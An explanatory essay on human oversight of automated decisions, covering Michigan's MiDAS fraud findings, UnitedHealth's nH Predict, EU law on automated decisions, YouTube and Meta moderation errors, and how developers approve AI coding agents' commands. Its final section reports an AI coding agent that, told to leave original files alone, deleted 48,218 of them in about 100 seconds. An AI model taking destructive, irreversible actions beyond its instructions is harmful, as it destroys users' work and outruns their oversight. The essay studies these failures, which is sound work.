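Many people never saw the questionnaire. The software searched claims up to six years old, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits and may have moved. Its emails told them to check their online accounts but didn't mention fraud, and it kept mailing letters to addresses after earlier ones had been returned. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not respond to her questionnaire and received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The questionnaire had been sent to her online account, and someone had logged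 in 22 times before the finding, so she may have had a chance to answer it, but failing to answer a questionnaire is not evidence of intent to deceive.

### Did staff make fewer errors than the software?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those it had made. According to the Associated Press (2017), a first review found errors in 93% of 22,427 automatic findings. The agency then reviewed findings in which staff had taken part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed nearly half of those reviewed by then. The agency published the final figures in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

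| Findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff took part, partial review | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Resolved by computer, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the comparison cannot establish that involving staff halves the error rate. Investigators may have received the cases with stronger evidence, where the software alone would also have made fewer mistakes. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on a failure to respond, and the US Department of Labor had found that most of the automatic findings it examined were of that type. Differences between the cases may therefore explain much of the gap in error rates.

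The two groups are also hard to separate. Staff who made a finding used the same if-then rules as the software. In one case, an employee typed in a claimant's answers from two years earlier, and the software closed the case about four hours later. An employee later swore that she had decided it. The agency's counts of automatic findings also differ. It told the court that about 14.8% of all fraud findings might have been automatic, but in its final review it classed 40,195 of 62,784 (64%) as resolved by computer.

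The comparison does show that involving staff was not enough. They took part in 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were still wrong. In the partial review, 72% of the reversals, or about 34 of every 100 findings reviewed, were cases where the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. So the staff were mostly passing on a bad input from the software instead of catching it.

The agency says most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. Software can often detect an overpayment once it has real weekly wages, and a wrong demand for repayment does limited harm if the person has time to dispute it before the agency collects. But a wrong finding of fraud multiplied the debt by five. This suggests that the software should only have flagged possible overpayments, and that a person who had heard the claimant's side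 should have made every finding of fraud.

Few people appealed in time, and many learned of the finding against them only after the 30-day deadline had passed. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, while the later review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

By August 2017, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that a separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement, which people received nearly nine years after the system's errors. The judge in *Cahoo* found strong evidence that the procedures had failed basic requirements of fairness but refused to let about 67,000 people sue as one group, because the errors had affected them in different ways. Thousands of people can therefore be harmed by the same kinds of software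 mistake and still each have to prove their own case. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors in 2023 because their procedures had not broken any clearly established law.

### When a guide becomes a target

MiDAS's decisions took effect without staff agreement. A dispute over insurance for older Americans concerns whether software that was officially only a guide had nearly the same power. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict to predict how many days a patient will need in rehabilitation, for instance in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement and ended coverage too early, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal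 Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide" in making decisions. The health news site STAT investigated and claimed that internal documents showed otherwise. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

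The freedom such a goal would leave staff depends on how managers applied it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal covered each patient, an employee who approved even one extra day would miss it, so staff would in effect have to enforce the prediction. If it covered the average over hundreds of patients, an employee could give one person five more days, but only by cutting five days from others. Either way, the goal would discourage correct overrides as much as mistaken ones, because it measures how closely staff follow the tool and not whether patients were ready to go home.

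The allegations remain unproven. The court has dismissed several claims under state law because federal Medicare law displaces them. The remaining claim is that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance plans, as Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) summarises. On 9 March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs can now seek evidence on whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, but that the order does not decide who is right.

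The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in the autumn. At a hearing on 1 September, a judge let UnitedHealth amend its formal answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026).

The most useful evidence would be a record of how often and in which direction staff departed from the prediction, and what happened to the patients afterwards. A low rate of departures alone would not prove the plaintiffs' case, because staff would also seldom depart from a tool that was nearly always right. Evidence that employees who approved longer stays got worse performance reviews would support their case much more strongly.

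### When a score counts as a decision

European law has a test for advice that people nearly always follow. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

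The test comes from a German woman's dispute with SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused her a loan because of her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her application. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract.

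The court gave two main reasons (Verfassungsblog, 2023). First, the German court that referred the case had said that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in people's right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank made a decision, applicants could not demand that information from SCHUFA, which had calculated the score.

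The ruling puts the legal duty on the scoring company as well as the lender, as the lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The ruling did not make credit scores illegal. The court sent the case back to Germany to determine whether German law contains a valid exception.

The test depends on how people use a score, not on what its maker calls it. A "guide" that staff followed in almost every case could therefore count as a decision, although the GDPR does not apply to UnitedHealth's American patients. The bail score would probably not count as a decision, since judges overrode more than half of its recommendations to detain.

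But the test measures how much people rely on a score, not how well they tell right scores from wrong ones. A bank could draw less strongly on the score by having an employee reject one recommendation in five at random, but this would leave applicants worse off if the score was any good. The bail judges who did worse than chance acted with considerable independence from the algorithm, and this did not help defendants.

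### What the EU requires of human overseers

Since 2018, the GDPR has given people the right to ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result when an automated decision is allowed because of a contract or consent. These rights would cover a system like MiDAS only if it relied on a contract or consent. If a national law authorised the system instead, that law would have to include suitable safeguards.

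The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before any decision goes wrong. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending law published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

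The EU AI Act would probably not cover MiDAS, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion. It makes no difference to the person accused of fraud whether the software learned its rules from data or a contractor wrote them.

### Does human oversight work?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the false assumption that people can provide this oversight. The evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. Green also argued that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed software and lets them and their vendors avoid responsibility when it does harm. The official who signed off takes the blame for an error they had little chance of catching.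 Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and little time.

Michigan's experience fits the first objection well, because staff took part in thousands of findings and missed a basic error in how the software treated wages. The bail study supports it only partly, because the judges were far from passive, but most of their interventions made the results worse. The AI Act's requirement to stay aware of automation bias would not help prevent harmful interventions like these. Awareness may not be enough even where people defer too much, since doctors trained to question AI still followed errors planted in its advice.

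There are still good reasons to keep the override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that a person may need to step in when the data contain errors or a case is unusual, and that people may see a human decision as more legitimate. One bail judge in ten beat the algorithm. Overrides can also reduce the harm from a flaw that affects a whole group. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how a risk score in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and how judges prevented some of that harm by regularly departing from it. In Kentucky, though, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The score was part of a bail reform, but racial gaps widened and total releases did not rise.

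These examples do not refute Green, who wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the terms of the rule, an agency would have to measure m and c before relying on them.

Even a crude version of this would have helped in Michigan. If the agency had checked 50 of the software's findings with the claimants and employers before launch, an error rate of either 44% or 85% would have been obvious. The agency could also have given staff another 50 findings and seen how many of the errors they caught.

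But a check before launch cannot catch every individual mistake. Michelle Davison did not respond to a questionnaire that MiDAS had sent to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived. In December 2014, she phoned the agency to unlock her online account and gave a homeless shelter as her new address. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and less than three weeks later the agency found her guilty of fraud. A claims examiner swore that he had made that decision himself and that his manager had approved it. Both had the power to stop the finding, and her new address was already in her file.

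## Content moderation: labels, removals and account bans

Social media companies make far more mistakes than Michigan's fraud software, which made tens of thousands of wrong findings in about two years. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports company figures showing that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrongly removed more than 52 million posts and other items in the third quarter of 2025. Most of these errors remove a single post, but a platform can also ban a person and wrongly accuse them of child exploitation. In nearly every case, the person can object only after the penalty is applied.

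### From a score to an action

Platforms use classifiers, programs that learn from earlier moderation decisions. A classifier gives each post a score, which we can treat as the estimated probability that the post breaks a particular rule. The platform sets score thresholds that determine which action it takes.

| Action | What happens to the post | Who can reject the output |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Nothing until a reviewer looks at it | The reviewer, beforehand |
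| Label | It stays up with a warning or extra information | Anyone who sees it |
| Reduced distribution | It stays up but fewer people see it | Hardly anyone, because the author may not know |
| Removal | It disappears | The author, by appealing |
| Account ban | It disappears with everything else the person has posted | The person, by appealing |

A flag is advice to a reviewer and a label is advice to viewers, while the other three actions are enforced. YouTube says its systems may act alone when they are highly confident, but usually flag a video to a reviewer first. Reviewers can't look at everything at once, so the order of the queue matters too. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook's software ranked posts for review by how serious the likely violation was and how far the post was likely to spread.

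Platforms often ban accounts after several smaller penalties. YouTube closes a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. Meta also counts strikes, but it can ban someone for a single violation it considers serious enough.

The right threshold depends on B, the good that a right output does, and H, the harm that a wrong one does. If a post's score is s, removing it is better than leaving it up when

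sB > (1 − s)H, or s > H / (B + H).

If B and H are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for a ban is 0.95. A company therefore needs more evidence to ban someone than to remove one of their posts.

### Rare violations and wrongful removals

Even a very accurate classifier will remove many harmless posts if few posts break the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. For violent and graphic content, the figure was 0.20% to 0.21%.

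Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and a classifier is right about 99% of the posts that break it and 99% of those that don't. Out of a million posts, the classifier removes 990 of the 1,000 that break the rule. It also removes 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 harmless posts, so about 91% of its removals are wrong.

The company could raise the threshold. If the classifier then removed only one harmless post in 10,000 but caught only 70% of violations, it would correctly remove 700 posts, wrongly remove 100, and leave 300 violating posts up. Meta made a similar trade-off in 2025, when it cut back its automated scanning. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's moderation mistakes fell by half, while violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook increased.

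Alternatively, the company could keep the low threshold and send all 10,980 posts to reviewers, who would have to check about 1% of everything people post. Most flags would still be wrong, but a wrong flag does little harm if the reviewer rejects it. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board, a panel of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a case where human review would have helped. A classifier removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta improved how its software reads such text. Over 30 days in 2023, that change helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

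Meta says about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. That is far higher than the 9% in the example, but an average can hide a category with many errors. If 95% of removals were in easy categories where Meta was right 95% of the time, and the other 5% were in a category where it was right only 20% of the time, the average would still be 91%. The figures cover pieces of content, so they don't show how many account bans were wrong.

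### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic closed offices where YouTube's reviewers worked. The company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. YouTube could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them would break no rules. It chose the software because it considered missed violations the greater danger. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

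Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals from YouTube's transparency reports before and after the switch.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
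| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The near-doubling of removals exaggerates the effect of the switch. YouTube had removed about two million fewer videos than normal in the first quarter, according to WARC (2020), a marketing research company. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports about 9 million removals in the second quarter of 2019, so removals rose 27% over the year.

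The success rate of appeals is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many videos people upload. *YouTube rarely reinstates removed videos* (2020) reports that the rate had also been just under a quarter in the first appeals figures YouTube released, so the 25% was not unusually low.

Still, nobody knows how many of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. The share was at least about 1.4%, based on the videos YouTube reinstated. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, it would be 50%, but creators who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal. Some creators who hadn't broken a rule probably didn't appeal either, since YouTube issued no strikes for most removals that a person hadn't reviewed.

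In September 2020, YouTube went back to using more human reviewers. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, explained why in a *Financial Times* interview, reprinted in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020). The moderation software was good at finding videos that might be harmful but often worse at deciding which ones to remove, especially for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. Mohan still valued its speed. More than half of the removed videos had no views, and more than 80% had fewer than ten.

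But YouTube had achieved similar speed when people still reviewed what the software flagged. YouTube (2018) reported that 76% of 6.7 million removed videos had come down before anyone watched them. The two sets of videos aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier figure suggests that much of the speed came from detecting videos early rather than from skipping human review.

Facebook, by contrast, removed less that spring. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half and its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%. Unless people had suddenly stopped posting such material, a lot of it stayed up. Both companies had too few reviewers and were going to make more errors, and YouTube chose to risk wrongful removals, which people could appeal.

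YouTube also limited the software's authority by withholding most strikes, which kept a wrong removal from counting towards the loss of a whole channel. It closed about 2 million channels in each of the two quarters, even though it removed almost twice as many videos in the second. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos in a more recent quarter, and about 15% of appeals succeeded.

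### Wrongful bans at Meta

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram. More than 500 contacted the BBC, many because Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan who never learned which post had caused her ban. She wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age, both in bikini tops, for children. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

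Another user, a former teacher from London, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the ban in June and confirmed it. Instagram apologised and restored the account at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC contacted Meta.

Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. It was also under pressure to act against real abuse, and said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. Even if 99% of those removals were correct, 6,350 were mistakes. Schneider (2025) notes in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta also changed its rules that month so that it could ban people for liking or saving child abuse content. Under this rule, one wrong judgement about a post could lead to bans for people who only liked it.

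The complaints continued as Meta gave AI more of the work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report about a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta banned them for fraud and rejected their appeal a week later. Another user, who had run a Juneteenth community group for 17 years, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta restored them only after the newspaper intervened.

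Software can also produce many such errors at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

None of this shows how common wrongful bans are, because people who deserved a ban may also complain, and many innocent people never reach a journalist. But the number of bans that Meta reversed after a press enquiry suggests that its appeals process was not working.

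### The Oversight Board's first ban case

In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because the posts were credible threats of severe violence (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026).

Meta's internal experts, not software, banned the account after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. The account was already close to the number of strikes that would have triggered an automatic ban. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, so the case is better evidence of harm from missed violations than from wrongful bans.

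The Board still criticised how Meta treats people it bans. According to one Meta page, a user may face a 30-day restriction after five strikes, but according to another, it takes ten. On Instagram, the only penalty between losing a post and losing the account is a temporary ban on live broadcasts, which many people never make. The Board wanted more intermediate penalties, such as letting a user read but not post.

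More than 750 people sent the Board comments that met its terms. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these experiences anecdotal, and it has no authority to hear such complaints as appeals.

The Board has not yet ruled on an automatic ban. Its next ban case, announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. A human reviewer found that violation too, and the user did not appeal.

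### Testing Meta's claim

Meta has defended its newer AI against critics by saying that, in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes this statement, made to the *Guardian*, in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. A Meta spokesman told the *New York Times* that the company's older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper asked about. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up.

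Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 removals, 900 right and 100 wrong. On Meta's figures, the AI would make 990 right removals and 87 wrong ones. That would be an improvement but would still leave many wrongful removals, which could be concentrated in a few languages.

The 13% also doesn't resolve the complaints about bans. It is an average across decisions, so Meta could make fewer mistakes overall and still wrongly ban more people. If older software made the bans, users need to know whether the new AI makes fewer wrongful bans than that software did, but Meta compared the AI with people.

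A fair test would start with a random sample of bans and of reported accounts that Meta left alone. Independent reviewers would judge each decision without knowing whether old software, new AI or a person had made it. Meta would then publish the error rates for all three, by rule and language. Suppose people are wrong in 10% of removals and AI is wrong in 8.7%, a 13% reduction. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 8,000 decisions from each, a tiny share of what Meta handles in a day.

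The reviewers need to be independent because Meta, according to The Decoder, trains its models on reviewers' past decisions. If those decisions contain a consistent mistake, the AI may repeat it, and a test scored by those reviewers would count it as correct. Meta is also starting to use AI to estimate how much violating content people see, so the same mistake could affect both the moderation and the estimate.

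The Oversight Board has asked platforms for simpler figures, including how many accounts they ban for a single violation and under which rule. If platforms also published the number of appeals, the share that succeeded and how long each took, the figures would show whether people were getting wrongful bans reversed without a journalist's help.

### When delay is the harm

For some content, most of the harm happens while it waits for a reviewer. Each time someone shares an image of child abuse, it harms the victim again. In sextortion, criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate images unless the person pays, and they may give the victim only hours to do so. Meta (2026) says it removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, so some of the account holders may have been innocent.

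A platform can hide a post at once and have someone review it afterwards. Let D be the harm that a violating post would do while waiting for review, and W the harm of hiding a harmless one for the same time. Hiding it first is better when

sD > (1 − s)W, or s > W / (D + W).

If an hour of a real attack video does 99 times as much harm as hiding a harmless video for an hour, the platform should hide any video that scores above 0.01. Nearly all the videos it hides might then be harmless, which is acceptable only if someone reviews them within the hour. This doesn't justify banning the person who posted the video, because a ban does much more harm than hiding a harmless video for an hour.

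Software can classify a file much more reliably when someone has already judged it. A platform keeps a bank of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images and videos that people have confirmed break the rules. When someone uploads a file, the software compares its fingerprint with those in the bank. It only has to determine whether two files are the same or nearly so, without estimating anyone's age or intentions. No caption or context could make a child abuse image acceptable, so blocking a match automatically is easy to justify.

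A new image isn't in the bank, so the software has to estimate whether the person is a child and whether the image is sexual, and it can get either wrong. A sensible design would hide a high-scoring new image immediately, but have a trained person look at it before banning the user.

Live-streamed attacks need both methods. In March 2019, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on a mosque live on Facebook. The footage was new, so it matched nothing in a bank, and Facebook's classifiers did not detect it. Once the company had the original, it could look for copies, and it reported removing about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so got through at first, partly because people had edited the video to change its fingerprint.

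A mistaken entry in a bank also leads to a wrongful removal each time someone posts the file. Meta mistakenly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to a bank, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. A few successful appeals over the same file should prompt a company to check the entry.

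### Appeals as a delayed override

An appeal lets someone override a removal or a ban after it has taken effect. Its value depends on how many wrong decisions it corrects and how much harm they have done by then. The share it corrects is roughly

c = P(the person appeals) × P(the appeal succeeds),

where both probabilities are for people whom the platform has wrongly penalised. YouTube's figures for spring 2020 give a sense of how low c can be. Successful appeals reversed 1.4% of removals, so if a tenth of the removals were wrong, appeals corrected about one error in seven. In Michigan, they corrected about a tenth at most.

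Speed matters because a late reversal may restore the account but not what the person lost. Someone whose holiday video reappears after two days has probably lost little, but a shop that gets its account back after two months may have lost customers for good. A Calgary musician who disputed a child exploitation ban told CTV News that he was still waiting for an answer after about 130 days. There is even less time to correct a mistake before an election. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. It questioned why the account was not in a programme that requires human review before Meta takes such a step.

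Appeals also fail when they only repeat the first review, because the same software will generally make the same mistake about the same post. The Oversight Board therefore wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and human reviewers to handle the difficult cases. A user can explain that a slur was a quotation or that a hacker posted an image only if they know what Meta thinks they did. One man who commented on the Board's case had received a final rejection with no reference number, so he could not ask anyone else to trace the decision.

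Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Many users don't believe this. Even if it is true, a reviewer who has only a few seconds and can see the software's verdict may just agree with it, as the inexperienced radiologists often did.

When a platform acts against a user, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay. It cannot leave complaints entirely to software, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body, but its rulings do not bind the platform. Most small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints.

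The Act doesn't require anyone to approve a removal or a ban before it takes effect, so it improves only the delayed override. It also works only if platforms comply. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that Meta still bans people and organisations without giving clear reasons. But the Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, and regulators could use that requirement to demand separate error rates for bans and for posts.

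### Labels instead of removal

A label leaves the post up and lets readers judge it. If the label is wrong, the author loses some credibility but keeps the post and the account. The Oversight Board recommended labels after a case about a video edited to make it look as if President Biden was touching his granddaughter inappropriately. The harm came from misleading viewers, so telling them about the edit could prevent much of it.

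Experiments suggest that labels are partly effective. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments involving 14,133 people. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among people with the least trust in fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9%. These were surveys, and people scrolling quickly through a real feed may pay less attention to labels.

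If removal would prevent all the sharing, then a label loses about three-quarters of the benefit. Ignoring the small harm from wrong labels, removal is better than a label when

p × 0.75B > (1 − p)H.

When 90% of removals would be right, removal is better than a label unless a wrong removal does more than 6.75 times as much harm as a right one does good. When only half would be right, a label is better if the harm is more than 0.75 times the good. This favours labels for posts that are hard to judge, such as disputed medical advice, as long as the labels are right often enough for readers to keep trusting them.

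Labels can also mislead people about posts that don't have them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have. If a platform can check only a small share of posts, labeling the false ones may therefore make the rest more believable.

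For some content a label does almost nothing, because it can correct a false belief but can't protect the privacy of the person shown. The Oversight Board rejected labels for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, because the harm comes from people seeing and sharing the image even if they know it is fake. Real abuse images and footage of a killing cause harm in the same way.

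## AI agents that act without asking

Moderation software chooses from a short list of actions, such as labelling a post or banning an account, whereas an AI agent can run almost any command its computer and passwords allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface are for software engineering, and most of the evidence on how people supervise agents also comes from programmers.

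### How text becomes a command

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A program around it turns some of that text into actions:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs commands.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to delete a folder of old tests.
3. The program compares the request with its permission settings, and may ask the user to approve it.
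4. If the settings or the user allow it, the program runs the command and sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it.

The third step determines how much authority the agent has.

| Setting | What happens to a command | What a person must do to stop a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes | It stays on the screen until the person runs it | Nothing |
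| The agent asks | It waits until the person approves it | Read the request and refuse |
| The agent acts alone | It runs at once | Interrupt in time, or undo it afterwards |

Under the first two settings, the agent's output is advisory, but approval is a check only if the person reads the request. If a developer approves a wrong command out of habit, it takes effect just as it would if the agent had acted alone.

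### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These figures alone, like override rates for drug alerts, do not show whether people are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if few commands were dangerous. To measure c, here the share of dangerous commands that people reject, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous.

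In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through their session. The command would not really run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Working developers may do better than the testers, who had no projects of their own to lose, or worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, so it had an interest in a low figure. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about six in ten.

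*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a university survey of 203 developers, also found that many often approved agents' actions without close review. The survey covered seven types of action, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type this way. The figure was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

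Developers who read the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

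An agent's requests for approval can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

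Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. That doesn't mean they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. But plans come up less often and are easier to understand than lines of code, so they may be a better place to ask for approval.

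### From approving to interrupting

People let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

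Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so people may switch off approvals because they are tired of them rather than because they trust the agent.

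Interrupting an agent works when it is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but is much less useful against a fast mistake. In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven tasks went well. During the last, the agent cleared a test area containing 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. It followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of the originals.

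Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files. An approval request might not have helped, because a command to clear a test area would have looked correct.

### Software that checks the agent

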